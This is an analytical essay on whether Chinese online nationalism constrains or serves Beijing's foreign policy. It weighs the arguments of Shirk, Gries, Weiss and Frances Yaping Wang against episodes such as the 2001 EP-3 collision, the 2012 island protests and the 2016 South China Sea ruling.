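# Whether online nationalism constrains or serves Beijing's foreign policy

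## Chinese nationalism online and the question in dispute

In April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter jet near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China detained the American crew after they landed on Hainan. In The Diplomat's interview *Jessica Chen Weiss*, the political scientist quotes John Keefe, who was special assistant to the American ambassador at the time. Keefe recalled that university students wanted to demonstrate, but the Chinese government forbade it and kept repeating that nobody should see the collision as a major affair in relations with the United States. Meanwhile, the two governments negotiated a face-saving compromise, and the crew went home.

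Chinese citizens now express such anger mainly online, in posts and campaigns on Weibo (a microblogging site), Douyin (the Chinese counterpart of TikTok), Bilibili (a video site) and WeChat (a messaging app with public accounts). Their target is usually a foreign government, company or celebrity that they believe has slighted China. Scholars disagree about how this online nationalism affects Chinese diplomacy. Some hold that it makes it hard for leaders to compromise when they want to. Others hold that the Communist Party produces and steers it. Weiss and others argue that leaders sometimes deliberately allow it, to convince foreign governments that Beijing cannot back down.

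The answer matters to anyone who negotiates with Beijing, including over AI. An American official who wants China to accept limits or inspections on its AI systems has to ask whether Xi Jinping, the party's leader, could defend them at home. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Xi met President Trump at Shenzhen airport in November 2026, a courtesy he had never before shown a foreign leader, two days after Washington tightened its controls on AI chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that he spoke of the need to "manage differences". Xi may have felt free to welcome Trump this way because he does not fear online nationalists, or because few of them cared about the chip rules, and one visit is not enough to tell which.

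### Who takes part

Popular nationalism is nationalist feeling and action by ordinary citizens. State nationalism is the party's nationalist messaging in editorials, school lessons and military parades. Much of the difficulty in studying them comes from their shared vocabulary. A post that repeats a newspaper slogan may come from a convinced citizen, a paid commentator or someone who thinks it wise to be seen agreeing.

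The party leadership decides what China wants from a dispute. Below it, the Central Propaganda Department tells the media what to cover and how, and the Cyberspace Administration of China supervises the platforms. The Foreign Ministry has to deal with the diplomatic consequences, but it cannot censor anything directly and must work through the Propaganda Department, as The Asan Forum's *Domestic Factors in China’s International Relations Discourse* explains. These bodies may want different things at any given time.

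State media convey the official line to the public. *People's Daily* speaks for the party's Central Committee, and other outlets follow its lead. The *Global Times*, a tabloid from the same publishing house, is more strident and nationalist, but it has also urged calm, once warning readers against "indulging anger and fantasizing confrontation" in the South China Sea.

The platforms are mostly private companies. They delete what regulators want removed and use algorithms to select what users see next. Schneider and Satoh (2026), in *What the West Ignores About China’s Digital Nationalism*, treat those algorithms as one of several causes of online nationalism, along with patriotic education and youth unemployment.

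Some people write nationalist posts for money. The state pays commentators, known as the "50-cent army", to promote the party line, while private commentators build an audience by accusing fellow citizens of lacking patriotism. The political scientist Rongbin Han also found "voluntary 50-centers", who defended the party unpaid. The authorities watched them warily instead of rewarding them, which would be odd if the government controlled online nationalists.

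Qian Huang, a media scholar at the University of Groningen, told The Irish Times that individuals start most online campaigns against supposedly unpatriotic people, and that state media join later, when the campaign suits an official goal (*Messi not the first high-profile target of online anger in China*, 2024). Her cases are mostly celebrities, brands and students abroad. It is less clear whether disputes between governments follow the same course, because the state often has a position on them before the public hears of them.

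### What "constrains" and "serves" would mean

This argument relies mainly on three terms from the study of international crises. The first is resolve, a government's willingness to accept losses rather than give way in a dispute. Other governments cannot see it directly, and every government has a reason to exaggerate it.

An audience cost is the loss of public approval that a leader suffers for making a threat or commitment and then backing down. Scholars developed the idea to describe elected leaders, whom voters can remove. Chinese leaders face no such vote, so a loss of approval would have to hurt them in another way, such as through unrest or rivals who use public disappointment against them.

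Bluster is vague, tough language that commits the speaker to no particular action. A warning that Tokyo "must be held fully responsible for the consequences" is an example, because it specifies neither the consequences nor a date. Weiss and Allan Dafoe, in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), call bluster "vague and ultimately empty threats". If the public likes bluster for its own sake, a leader can sound fierce and do nothing without incurring an audience cost.

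If popular anger constrains Chinese leaders, they should harden policy against their own wishes when anger rises, and they should lose something they care about if they back down. Leaders who already wanted a tough line will take one whether or not the public is angry, so a hard policy that follows an outburst is weak evidence of constraint unless there is some sign that they had preferred to settle.

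Nobody seriously doubts that online nationalists put pressure on Beijing. *Gripped by Fear* (Stevens 2025) describes patriotic users who fault the government for not being tough enough abroad, and adds that such complaints need not mean they reject the status quo. Chinese academics and officials call nationalist opinion a double-edged sword and write more about its dangers than its uses. Yet most of the Chinese writings that The Asan Forum surveys also describe internet users and the mass media as having only limited power to set the foreign policy agenda.

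If anger instead serves the leadership, it should rise when officials have a use for it and fade when they do not. Backing down should also be easy, because the same newspapers and censors that stirred people up can calm them down. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* compares the Chinese system to a dam with hundreds of sluice gates, which officials open to direct public feeling towards one dispute or another. The comparison leaves some room for the opposing view, since officials could steer anger without having created it. The test is whether they can contain it when the leadership wants them to.

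A third possibility, which combines parts of the other two, is that leaders may deliberately accept a constraint because it gives them leverage. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, starts from the danger that a nationalist crowd poses to an authoritarian government. The crowd may turn on its rulers, and dispersing it is risky and politically damaging. A government that expected to settle would be foolish to take that risk. So when Beijing lets people march, foreign governments learn that it probably means to stand firm. Once the protests have begun, backing down would also hurt the government more than before, which gives the other side more reason to concede.

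Conversely, when Beijing stifles a protest, it reassures the other side, according to ChinaFile's summary of Weiss's book *Powerful Patriots*. Doing so offends China's own patriots, and a government would hardly do that unless it wanted a deal. Weiss interprets the 2001 ban on student marches this way.

On this view, anger should rise after a provocation wherever officials choose to let it. Retreat should be fairly easy early on and hard once protest has spread. Unlike the other two views, this one also requires officials to have partial but not full control over the anger. If they could switch it off at will, permitting it would risk nothing and foreign governments could ignore it. Foreign governments also could not infer anything about officials' intentions from anger that officials were unable to stop.

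Online anger fits this theory less well than street protest does. Deleting posts is much easier than clearing a square, so tolerating posts risks less and should convey less resolve. Asia Society reports a survey experiment in which Vietnamese respondents seem to have reasoned this way. They tended to see Chinese online nationalism as a bluff and street protests as a credible sign of resolve.

The same event can still fit all three views. Someone who believes nationalism constrains Beijing will say that the 2001 ban damaged the government's patriotic credentials. Someone who believes the party controls nationalism will say that the students stayed home when told to. Weiss will say that Washington understood the signal. To choose between these views, a researcher would need to know how much the ban damaged the government's credentials, and nobody measured that.

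Even careful measurement can leave the matter open. Wong (2026), in *Forecasting the use of force*, set two theories against each other in the Taiwan Strait. If public threats tie leaders' hands, military escalation should follow them; if the threats are bluster, escalation should become less likely. Wong scored 1,111 *People's Daily* articles on Taiwan from 2016 to 2022 by the share of their words that came from a list of 19 threatening phrases. When the daily score rose by one percentage point, the odds of escalation the next day were 2.7 times as high. (That is a large rise: the most threatening article of all scored about two.)

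This is decent evidence that the threats were more than bluster, but much weaker evidence that they constrained anyone. We would see the same pattern if the leadership had already decided on a show of force and had its newspaper print threats the day before. Wong's model also measures what the party printed, not popular anger.

### The episodes in dispute

Much of the evidence comes from a small number of quarrels:

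- **1999:** NATO aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and crowds attack American diplomatic missions in China.
- **2001:** The EP-3 collides with a Chinese fighter, and Beijing forbids street protest.
- **2005:** Crowds march against Japan over history textbooks and its bid for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.
- **2008:** Protesters disrupt the Olympic torch relay in Paris, and Chinese shoppers boycott the French supermarket chain Carrefour.
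- **2012:** Japan nationalises three of the disputed Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands, and protests spread across China.
- **2016:** A tribunal in The Hague rules against China's claims in the South China Sea, and South Korea agrees to host an American missile defence system, THAAD.
- **2021:** Chinese users turn on H&M and other clothing brands over their statements about cotton from Xinjiang.
- **2022:** Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan.
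- **2025:** Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, speaks of defending Taiwan, and China cancels flights, tours and concerts.
- **2026:** Chinese brands drop the footballer Kylian Mbappé over a joke about a "Chinese dictator", three weeks before Xi welcomes Trump to Shenzhen.

### Why the question is hard to settle

Only the people who made a decision know whether public anger changed it, and they deliberate in secret. Their later statements are of limited help, because negotiators gain by claiming that their public will not let them give way. Wen Jiabao, then China's premier, cited sensitive opinion at home when he negotiated with the United States over the exchange rate, and he may have been sincere. A nationalist activist told Weiss that "the government uses us when it suits their purpose" and suppresses them when it does not, which lets Beijing "play the public opinion card" with Japan.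 A senior Chinese diplomat, however, told her he was worried because public opinion was growing more influential and many of its voices were irrational. He would have had reason to say this to an American scholar whether or not it was true.

Censorship distorts the rest of the record by removing some moderate opinion as well as criticism of the party. In December 2025, during the quarrel over Takaichi's remarks, a WeChat essayist praised the Japanese singer Ayumi Hamasaki for performing to an empty arena in Shanghai after official pressure had cancelled her concert. Censors deleted the essay, but it survives in China Digital Times' *CDT's “404 Deleted Content Archive” Summary for December 2025, Part One* (2026). The archive holds only a small fraction of what is deleted, so it cannot show how common such views were. It does show that they existed and that a foreign diplomat reading WeChat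 a week later would have missed this one.

The Mbappé affair is a stranger case of the same problem. Mbappé had laughed at a picture of his face on what was apparently Mao Zedong's body. At least three Chinese brands ended their deals with him and the state broadcaster suspended Spanish league football, according to HRIC (2026), the newsletter of the group Human Rights in China. ABC Color's *¿Por qué se disculpó Mbappé?* (2026) reported that official media would not repeat the word "dictator" and that Weibo users complained they could not find out what he had said. A count of angry posts that week would have mixed people who objected to the joke with people who knew only that someone had insulted China.

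Street protest is more visible than online nationalism but no easier to interpret. The authorities watch Beijing and Shanghai most closely, and foreign diplomats and reporters tend to live there. Weiss warns against drawing conclusions from a handful of places where a protest may be scripted or conspicuously absent. Wallace and Weiss count 377 anti-Japanese protests across 208 Chinese cities, which gives the warning some force.

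Finally, the loudest users are not a reliable guide to public opinion. Stroup (2022), in *Chinese Nationalism*, points out that nationalist activists make up a very small segment of China's population, and that researchers have done little to find out how far other people share their views. Researchers also favour protests and boycotts, which are rare. Silence is hard to interpret as well. Huang notes that Chinese celebrities now have to post something on patriotic anniversaries, because users treat a missing post as a lack of patriotism. If people post to stay out of trouble, China will look more nationalist online than it is, but the posts alone cannot show by how much.

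## The case that popular anger corners Chinese leaders

Susan Shirk's *China: Fragile Superpower* (2007) makes the best-known case that popular nationalism can push Beijing into confrontations it would rather avoid. As the deputy assistant secretary of state responsible for relations with China in the Clinton administration, Shirk kept noticing how much Chinese officials worried about politics at home. In the Carnegie Council's *China* (2007), the transcript of a talk on the book, she says that the country's leaders look like giants from abroad but feel like "scared children".

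### Shirk's argument

The argument starts in 1989, when pro-democracy protests spread from Tiananmen Square to more than 130 other cities. The leadership split over how to respond, and the party survived because the army obeyed orders to crush the protests. Communist governments in Eastern Europe fell at about the same time. Since then, Shirk argues, Chinese leaders have tried above all to prevent widespread unrest, keep their quarrels out of public view and keep the army loyal. The police can handle protests by laid-off workers or angry farmers as long as the leaders stay united. If the leaders split, people may decide it is safe to join an opposition.

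Shirk has some anecdotal evidence that this fear affects foreign policy. Several insiders told her that Jiang Zemin, then China's president, stayed up on the night of the 1999 embassy bombing to write a memo about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement whose followers had surrounded the leadership compound a few weeks earlier. She thinks the party bused students to the American embassy so that they would not march on their own government.

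She then turns to what the party can offer people in return for their support. *China*, a review on Antiwar.com, quotes a passage of the book in which she writes that "almost no one believes in Communist ideology anymore". The party therefore promoted nationalist themes in schools and the media, and its reputation came to depend on how well it defended China's honour. Jiang and his successor, Hu Jintao, also lacked the prestige of Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping. Mao's government gave up its claim to war reparations from Japan in 1972, and it is hard to picture Jiang or Hu doing the same.

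Chinese readers once had little more than the *People's Daily* and the evening television news. By 2007 they also had city tabloids and news websites, and China had 132 million internet users. Shirk explains in *Changing Media, Changing Foreign Policy in China* that editors competing for readers choose stories they expect to resonate, so they run many about Japan, Taiwan and the United States. The *Global Times* targeted young, well-off readers with what an extract from Oxford University Press (2011) calls "often sensational nationalistic reporting". Censors still set limits, but the public could now follow quarrels that diplomats might once have settled quietly.

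The result, in Shirk's account, is a government that is cautious on most issues, because conflict would endanger the economic growth it needs to keep people in work. But she argues that its leaders feel they have to look tough on Japan, Taiwan and, to a lesser degree, the United States. She told Oxford University Press, her publisher, that after a perceived provocation they might make threats they could not back down from without risking their support at home. That risk is an audience cost, although she does not use the term there.

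Taiwan is the clearest example. Many people in China believe that the party would fall if Taiwan declared independence and Beijing did not respond with force. Shirk suspects that this is a myth, but she thinks it matters anyway because the leaders believe it and will act as if it were true. Her argument is hard to refute because it depends on what a few men privately fear. A poll showing that most Chinese people do not want a war would not refute it.

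Shirk adds that leaders who are losing support might "wag the dog" by playing up a foreign threat to distract the public. Yoshihara (2008), in *China, Fragile Superpower*, a review for American naval officers, presents this as the main point of Shirk's book. But a leader who starts a quarrel to distract the public is using nationalism, which is different from being unable to end a quarrel because of it. Both may come from the same insecurity, and a theory that includes both can explain almost any tough policy after the fact.

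### The precedent of 1919

Chinese leaders have historical reasons to worry about patriots. According to Shirk, they see a similar pattern in the fall of the Qing dynasty in 1911 and the Nationalist government's defeat in the civil war in 1949. Both times, nationalism united urban and rural people who had domestic grievances against rulers who seemed too weak to resist foreign pressure.

The most famous case is the May Fourth Movement. In 1919 the Paris Peace Conference left Japan in control of former German possessions in Shandong province. On 4 May, about 5,000 students in Beijing demonstrated against the decision. According to Macmillan's *The Rise of Nationalist China*, a history textbook, the movement they started opposed both foreign domination and China's own warlord government. By the end of June that government had dismissed three officials whom the protesters called traitors, and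 its delegates in Paris had refused to sign the peace treaty. Several participants in the movement helped found the Communist Party two years later, so it is hard for the party to teach that such protests are unpatriotic.

The obvious weakness in the comparison is that the government of 1919 had little control. Central authority had nearly collapsed in 1916, and local military leaders held most of the power. Today's party has a loyal army, facial-recognition cameras and volunteers watching the gates of housing compounds. May Fourth shows how quickly anger at foreigners can turn on a government that gives in to them, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a strong state could survive that anger. Shirk would answer that nobody in the leadership wants to take that risk.

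### Nationalists as judges of the party

In *China's New Nationalism* (2004), the political scientist Peter Gries argues that the party has lost its monopoly on deciding what counts as patriotic. "The fate of the nation is no longer the Party's exclusive dominion," he writes (quoted in Rawnsley 2006, *Peter Hays Gries, China's New Nationalism. Pride, Politics and Diplomacy*). The party says it deserves to rule because it stood up to foreign powers. Popular nationalists accept this reasoning, so they complain when the party does not stand up to foreign powers.

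Gries (2008), in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, says popular anger leaves officials to choose between taking a harder line, which antagonises a foreign government, and ignoring the complaints, which loses them some of their standing at home. He thinks Beijing took the harder line with Junichiro Koizumi, Japan's prime minister from 2001 to 2006. Koizumi repeatedly visited the Yasukuni Shrine, where Japan honours its war dead, including 14 convicted war criminals. Popular anger grew until, in Gries's words, no top Chinese leader would "commit political suicide" by meeting him. Diplomacy nearly stopped, although China's economy needed stable relations with Japan.

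Ignoring the complaints also hurts the government. When the CNN commentator Jack Cafferty called the Chinese "goons and thugs" in 2008, the Foreign Ministry demanded an apology three times, and internet users still mocked the ministry as impotent. Cai reported in *Pelosi, Taiwan and the perils of Chinese nationalism* that a ministry spokeswoman had to ask a disappointed public to be "rational patriots" after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

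Gries also points out that people can use the party's standard for purposes it never intended. Some Chinese liberals argued that Taiwan would never join a country without basic political freedoms, so the party should liberalise if it was serious about unification. And many of the people who protested against Western coverage of Tibet in 2008 lived abroad. Gries accepts that their schooling in China had shaped their views, but they had access to uncensored news.

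The argument is weakest where it claims that public complaints shape policy. Rawnsley accepts that leaders had to respond to popular anger over the embassy bombing and the EP-3 collision, but says this does not prove that public opinion plays an important role in making foreign policy. I think the Koizumi case has the same problem. Gries gives no evidence that Hu Jintao wanted to meet Koizumi but did not dare to, and Hu had his own reasons to object to the shrine visits.

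Later events do not settle the question either. Shinzo Abe replaced Koizumi in September 2006, and by the following April Shirk was describing a "gentlemen's agreement" between Abe and Hu about Yasukuni. The Chinese public had presumably not warmed to Japan in seven months. Perhaps public anger had never been the obstacle. Or perhaps Hu needed a concession on the shrine because he could not face the public without one, in which case public anger increased what Japan had to offer for a deal but did not prevent it.

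### Memory

In a 2013 article on nationalism as a constraint on Beijing's foreign policy, Ning Liao framed the problem as a choice between "presentist" and "cultural" memory. Presentist memory is whatever version of the past suits those who hold power now, while people inherit cultural memory through families, rituals and stories, and rulers have to work with it. If Chinese memories of foreign humiliation are cultural, the party cannot simply tone them down when it wants better relations with Tokyo.

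Many Chinese scholars write as though popular anger limits what China's leaders can do. Wang Jisi, quoted by The Asan Forum, says Chinese people follow foreign policy more closely than Americans do because they connect it with the survival of the nation. Others describe a "vicious cycle" in which a disappointing decision angers the public, and that anger leaves officials with fewer options in the next dispute.

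Shirk herself cites surveys that found young people to be more anti-Japanese than their elders, who had lived through the occupation. This finding fits the presentist account better, since much of the young people's hostility must have come from schools and newspapers. But people remember as adults what they learned as children, so even a memory that the state created can limit what the state does for a long time.

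### What would count as evidence

Chinese leaders deliberate in secret, so outsiders cannot check whether a public outcry made them drop a planned settlement. It would be easier to see leaders being punished for an unpopular compromise, but leaders who fear punishment will rarely make one. A lack of punished leaders is therefore only weak evidence against the theory that popular anger constrains them.

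The remaining test is to compare disputes. If Shirk is right, Beijing should be more rigid where the public is angry and more flexible where few people are paying attention. The comparison is fair as long as the disputes matter about equally to the leadership for other reasons. Taiwan is a poor case because any Chinese government would probably care about it a great deal, even without public anger.

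### Shirk's change of emphasis

Shirk made a comparison of this kind, and the result counted against her own argument. Between 2006 and 2008, Chinese law enforcement ships and fishing boats began ramming Vietnamese and Philippine vessels in the South China Sea. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Susan L. Shirk* (2023), she says this puzzled her because those waters had not been a focus of popular nationalism. Her book *Overreach* (2022) instead attributes the ramming to how the government worked under Hu, when agencies exaggerated threats to win power and money, and the top leaders approved one another's projects.

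Meanwhile, the Australian Institute of International Affairs' review of *Overreach* notes that Hu was fairly conciliatory towards Japan and courted Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou. So for several years China grew rougher on issues the public wasn't watching while staying fairly mild on the ones that angered people most. This is nearly the opposite of what the earlier book would lead us to expect.

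In her account of the Xi years, the pressure comes from above. Officials who fear Xi's purges prove their loyalty by taking his policies further than he may have intended, and they do not dare to report the harm. Popular nationalism plays only a small part in this. She concludes from the quieter periods in relations with Japan and Taiwan that "the top leadership can manage popular nationalism if it so chooses".

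That is a large concession from the person who made the original case, but it does not completely refute the case, because the first book was mainly about crises. A government that can keep the public calm through several years of decent relations might still lose control in the week after a collision at sea. Shirk also still expects trouble if the economy fails. In The China Project's *Xi's overreach*, she says that a party unable to deliver prosperity would be left with "nationalism and distraction". But leaders would then again be using nationalism to divert attention from problems at home, which would not mean that the public had cornered them.

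Xi's personal power could make him either less or more vulnerable to popular anger. He has purged the rivals who might have used a foreign humiliation against him, but he also has nobody else to blame for one. Yuan's *Perils of Preaching Nationalism Play Out on Chinese Social Media* quotes Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, who calls nationalism a pillar of Xi's own legitimacy as well as the party's.

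Stevens makes the most direct recent case that the fear persists. He argues that leaders judge how much room they have in foreign policy chiefly by monitoring online opinion. He says they worry most about young, urban, middle-class people, whose prospects have worsened with the economy and whose anger over a territorial dispute can spread to other issues. If leaders do rely on online opinion, they probably overestimate the demand for toughness, because fringe voices exploit the internet far more actively than the mainstream does, as the political scientist Minxin Pei told the Council on Foreign Relations.

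Stevens's main evidence that Xi gives way to the public is that he abandoned the zero-Covid policy in December 2022, days after the police had put down protests against it. I think this supports the constraint view less than it seems to, because the protesters' grievance was domestic and because Xi kept his job after dropping, almost overnight, a policy closely tied to his name. If he could survive that, he could probably survive an embarrassing compromise with Washington.

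### A constraint of the party's own making

The obvious objection is that the party chose and taught the nationalism that supposedly traps it. Shirk writes that China's leaders "have been largely responsible for the trend". The China Project's *Do we really need to worry so much about Chinese nationalism?* goes further, arguing that the party-state has also prevented nationalism from becoming a force that could hijack its agenda. The National Bureau of Asian Research accepts that nationalists can cause the party problems, but adds that the party can safely leave some of their demands unanswered, probably all the more because nobody elected it.

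The usual reply is that a constraint's origin tells us little about its strength. A government that chooses to borrow money still has to repay it. Gries argues that the police can clear any nationalist demonstration, but each time they do so, the party weakens its claim to be the nation's defender. Stevens quotes a protester outside the Japanese embassy in 2012 who said that school had taught him and others to be anti-Japanese, so for the government to stop them now "would be like slapping their own mouths".

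The party does sometimes restrain online nationalists. In June 2024 a man with a knife attacked a Japanese woman and her child at a bus stop in Suzhou and killed a Chinese woman who tried to stop him. Some internet users called her a traitor. The *Global Times* condemned them, and the authorities made Weibo and other platforms issue statements against extreme nationalism. Three months later, another attacker killed a ten-year-old Japanese boy in Shenzhen. Officials can delete a post in minutes, but it takes longer to change the nationalist views a generation learned at school, and many of that generation are now officials.

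The reply shows that a constraint the party created can still bind it, but leaves open how much this one troubles China's leaders. In 2007 Shirk advised Beijing to calm nationalist feeling, partly by no longer celebrating every anniversary of Japanese aggression. Xi has mostly done the opposite, and in 2013 he called for a renewed effort to make young people believe in the party. Leaders who felt badly trapped by popular nationalism would presumably stop encouraging it. Either the constraint does not trouble Xi much, or he values nationalism at home more than freedom of manoeuvre abroad. In the second case the constraint is real, but he accepted it knowingly and is less likely than Jiang or Hu to be trying to escape it.

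## The case that the party makes and steers the anger

China's Patriotic Education Law, which took effect on 1 January 2024, requires schools to teach love of country at every stage, parents to teach it at home, and internet companies to produce and spread patriotic material. It also forbids people to deny the deeds of national heroes or glorify wars of aggression. Scholars who think the party uses nationalism see the law as the latest step in a project more than thirty years old.

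### Patriotic education and state-led nationalism

The party began its push for patriotic education after the Tiananmen crackdown. Within days, Deng Xiaoping told army commanders that the party's biggest mistake of the previous decade had been to neglect political education. In 1994 the Central Committee issued an outline for patriotic education from kindergarten to university. Textbooks had mostly presented modern history as a class struggle that the party won. They now gave more space to what foreign powers had done to China in the century before 1949, and schools took pupils to museums and battlefields to learn the same history.

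The political scientist Suisheng Zhao called the result "state-led nationalism" in a 1998 article on the campaign. In his account, leaders taught people to identify the nation with the party-state, so that an attack on the party would look like an attack on China. He also calls this nationalism pragmatic, because leaders encourage it when it helps them hold the country together and restrain it when it threatens trade or relations with Washington.

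There is good evidence that Chinese schooling can change political attitudes. In a 2017 study, Davide Cantoni and four colleagues examined a new politics curriculum that reached different provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010, so they could compare Peking University students who had used the new textbooks with students who had just missed them. The students who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. But the study was mainly about political and economic institutions, and a general attitude learned at school does not determine how angry someone will be about a dispute over a particular island ten years later.

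Zhao came to think that the restraint had weakened. In a 2013 article describing a "strident turn" in Chinese nationalism, he argued that the government had kept popular nationalists from dictating foreign policy before 2008, but then became readier to do what they asked. He thought this was partly because it had grown more responsive to public opinion, but mainly because the state and the nationalist public had both come to want a more muscular China.

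This helps the instrumental view less than it might seem to, because when the leaders and the public want the same thing, an observer cannot tell from the policy which is following the other. Zhao's later work, *The Dragon Roars Back*, puts more weight on the leaders, treating Mao, Deng and Xi as the "game-changers" whose visions and personal power altered the course of Chinese foreign policy.

### From censorship to "channelling"

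Education shapes public opinion over decades, but a government also has to deal with it during a dispute that may last a week. Chinese officials call this *yulun yindao*, or "channelling public opinion". According to The Asan Forum, the term came into use under Hu Jintao, replacing an older term for the media's duty to guide the public. Channelling still includes censorship, but officials put more effort into turning a story to the leadership's advantage than into suppressing it.

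Some of this is ordinary public relations. In December 2013 the Foreign Ministry invited more than a hundred citizens to discuss foreign policy with its officials, called the event a "spontaneous talk", and made sure the press covered it. *People's Daily* ran a web forum on international affairs with over 1.1 million registered users. Other methods leave people less choice, such as the orders editors often receive to print only the version of events on foreign issues put out by Xinhua, the state news agency.

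Chinese academics generally approve of channelling and want more of it. Some of them attribute crude nationalism to the public's low *suzhi* (quality or upbringing) and conclude that the state should educate people better. Chen Jian, a retired Chinese diplomat, was more forgiving. He recalled that when Mao's rival Chiang Kai-shek was taken captive, Mao first wanted to kill him and then decided he would be useful against Japan. Chen argued that if Mao could react irrationally to an unexpected event, so could ordinary people. He thought officials should accept such reactions without letting them sway policy much, and evidently believed they could.

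### Wang's theory of media campaigns

The political scientist Frances Yaping Wang has the most precise account of when the party stirs people up. She asks why the party sometimes draws attention to a dispute that it could have kept quiet, which is harder to explain than censorship. In *The Art of Persuasion*, Wang (2025) adds that the government does not always follow these campaigns with aggressive policy and sometimes does very little.

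She argues that the government compares the policy it wants with the policy the public wants, and runs a campaign only when the two differ. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Professor Frances Wang Addresses Art of State Manipulation in New Book*, a report of a talk she gave, calls this "misalignment theory". If leaders want to be tough and the public does not, they run a mobilisation campaign to make people angry. If the public is angrier than the leaders, the leaders run a pacification campaign, which gives the dispute heavy attention to calm people down.

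| | Public prefers moderation | Public prefers a hard line |
|---|---|---|
| **State prefers a hard line** | Mobilisation campaign (Vietnam, 1979) | No campaign needed (the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands, 2012, an imperfect fit) |
| **State prefers moderation** | No campaign needed (the Tajik border, settled in 2011) | Pacification campaign (the South China Sea ruling, 2016) |

China had helped Vietnam, a socialist ally, fight the United States. In 1978 Chinese newspapers began to report at length on Vietnam's mistreatment of its ethnic Chinese minority and on border incidents. China invaded in February 1979 and withdrew a month later, but border fighting continued through much of the 1980s. The media campaign lasted a decade, and Frances Yaping Wang's *The Art of State Persuasion* (2024) treats it as one of the most extensive in Chinese history.

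China settled its territorial dispute with Tajikistan by accepting about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed. Nationalists could have called that a surrender, but few Chinese people knew about the dispute. Since nobody was angry, the government had no reason to publicise the compromise.

The 2012 case is harder to fit into the table. After Japan bought three of the islands, Beijing sent patrol ships and crowds were already marching, so by Wang's reasoning the government had nobody left to persuade. Yet state media attacked Japan loudly that September. Wang defines a campaign as a deliberate surge in coverage, too sharp to be the media's natural reaction to events. Any newspaper might have covered this story heavily, but it is hard to tell where a natural reaction ends when the party owns the main newspapers.

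Pacification campaigns are the most original part of the theory. *The Dog that Barks* (Wang 2018) compares a government running such a campaign to a dog that barks but does not bite. The government takes up the public's complaint in fierce language because nationalists, as Wang said in her talk, "tend to equate a moderate foreign policy with weakness or failure". Once people believe that the government shares their anger, it lets them vent online and then steers them towards a moderate policy.

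The venting stage relies on the safety-valve idea that a state can tolerate some angry expression to keep pressure from building up against it. A 2002 experiment by the psychologist Brad Bushman gives reason to doubt that this works. Students who hit a punching bag while thinking about someone who had insulted them ended up angrier than students who sat quietly. The experiment did not test posting on Weibo, but if venting there also prolongs anger, any calming effect would have to come from the other parts of the campaign.

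Wang tested the theory on 19 Chinese crises over territory and reports strong support for it. For each crisis, she compared the public's mood and the government's intentions with whether a campaign took place. The test's weak point is the evidence for mood and intentions. China had no independent opinion polls during the earlier crises, and the government's intentions were secret. Wang has declassified documents for 1979, but where there are none, researchers may be tempted to infer from a peaceful ending that the leaders had wanted peace all along. Almost any loud campaign that ends peacefully will then look like pacification.

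The theory also makes official rhetoric harder to interpret. Wong's study of Taiwan found that threats in *People's Daily* tended to precede military escalation, whereas in a pacification campaign harsh language should precede moderation. The two are compatible because an average across hundreds of articles may hide a few pacification campaigns. But a foreign diplomat reading the newspaper during a crisis would need to know which kind of campaign it was, and that depends on intentions he cannot see.

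### The South China Sea ruling of 2016

On 12 July 2016, in a case brought by the Philippines, a tribunal in The Hague ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to most of the South China Sea. *People's Daily* posted a map of China that included the disputed waters, with a caption saying that China could not be even a little smaller. Film stars and millions of other users shared it. Chinese officials dismissed the ruling as waste paper.

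Andrew Chubb and Wang examined this campaign in a 2023 article subtitled "Four Birds with One Stone", arguing that one campaign can serve several purposes. The main possible purposes here are to distract people from trouble at home, prepare them for a risky policy, impress foreign governments and calm people who were already angry.

Distracting people from the economy is the least convincing main purpose, because the tribunal chose the date. Beijing had also spent months collecting statements of support from other governments, which is more effort than a distraction would need.

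No risky policy followed, which suggests that the aim was not to prepare the public for one. Foreign governments worried that China would build a base on Scarborough Shoal, a reef it had seized from the Philippines in 2012, or declare an air defence zone over the South China Sea, but it did neither. In October 2016, Beijing welcomed the new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, and Filipino fishermen were soon working near the shoal again.

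Some of the campaign was clearly meant for foreigners. The air force published photographs of a bomber over Scarborough Shoal, and a video defending China's claims ran on a screen in Times Square. But the government also tried to keep Chinese citizens calm. Police guarded the Philippine embassy in Beijing. When small crowds picketed branches of KFC because they believed Washington was behind the ruling, state media told them that this was not patriotism. The government would have had little reason to criticize them if it had been trying to raise anger.

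Wang therefore treats 2016 as a pacification campaign, and I think the evidence supports her. The public was easy to pacify, though. China rejected the ruling and kept control of everything it already held, and Duterte wanted Chinese investment and was willing to set the ruling aside. Beijing was asking the public to accept talks with a friendly president, which is much easier to accept than a loss.

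### Whether leaders start quarrels to distract people

Scholars who have tested the diversion hypothesis against China's use of force have found little support for it. The hypothesis is that if the party can raise anger when it likes, it may do so when it is in trouble at home. Journalists often turn to this explanation when China's economy slows.

Alastair Iain Johnston's 1998 study of China's military disputes between 1949 and 1992 found no relationship between domestic unrest and the use of force abroad. M. Taylor Fravel's work suggests that insecurity at home instead made China more willing to compromise. In a 2005 article he counted 23 territorial disputes since 1949 and found that China had offered compromises in 17, typically when the regime felt insecure. After the Tibetan revolt of 1959, it settled with several neighbours whose help it needed to control its borders, and after 1989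 it settled with several more.

The best-known possible counterexample is Mao's 1958 shelling of Jinmen and Mazu, islands held by Taiwan. Thomas Christensen argues that Mao wanted a crisis to help him mobilise people for the Great Leap Forward, his plan to industrialise China very quickly. On that account, domestic politics did drive the crisis, but Mao was trying to get people to work harder for his programme, not to cover up its failure, which came later.

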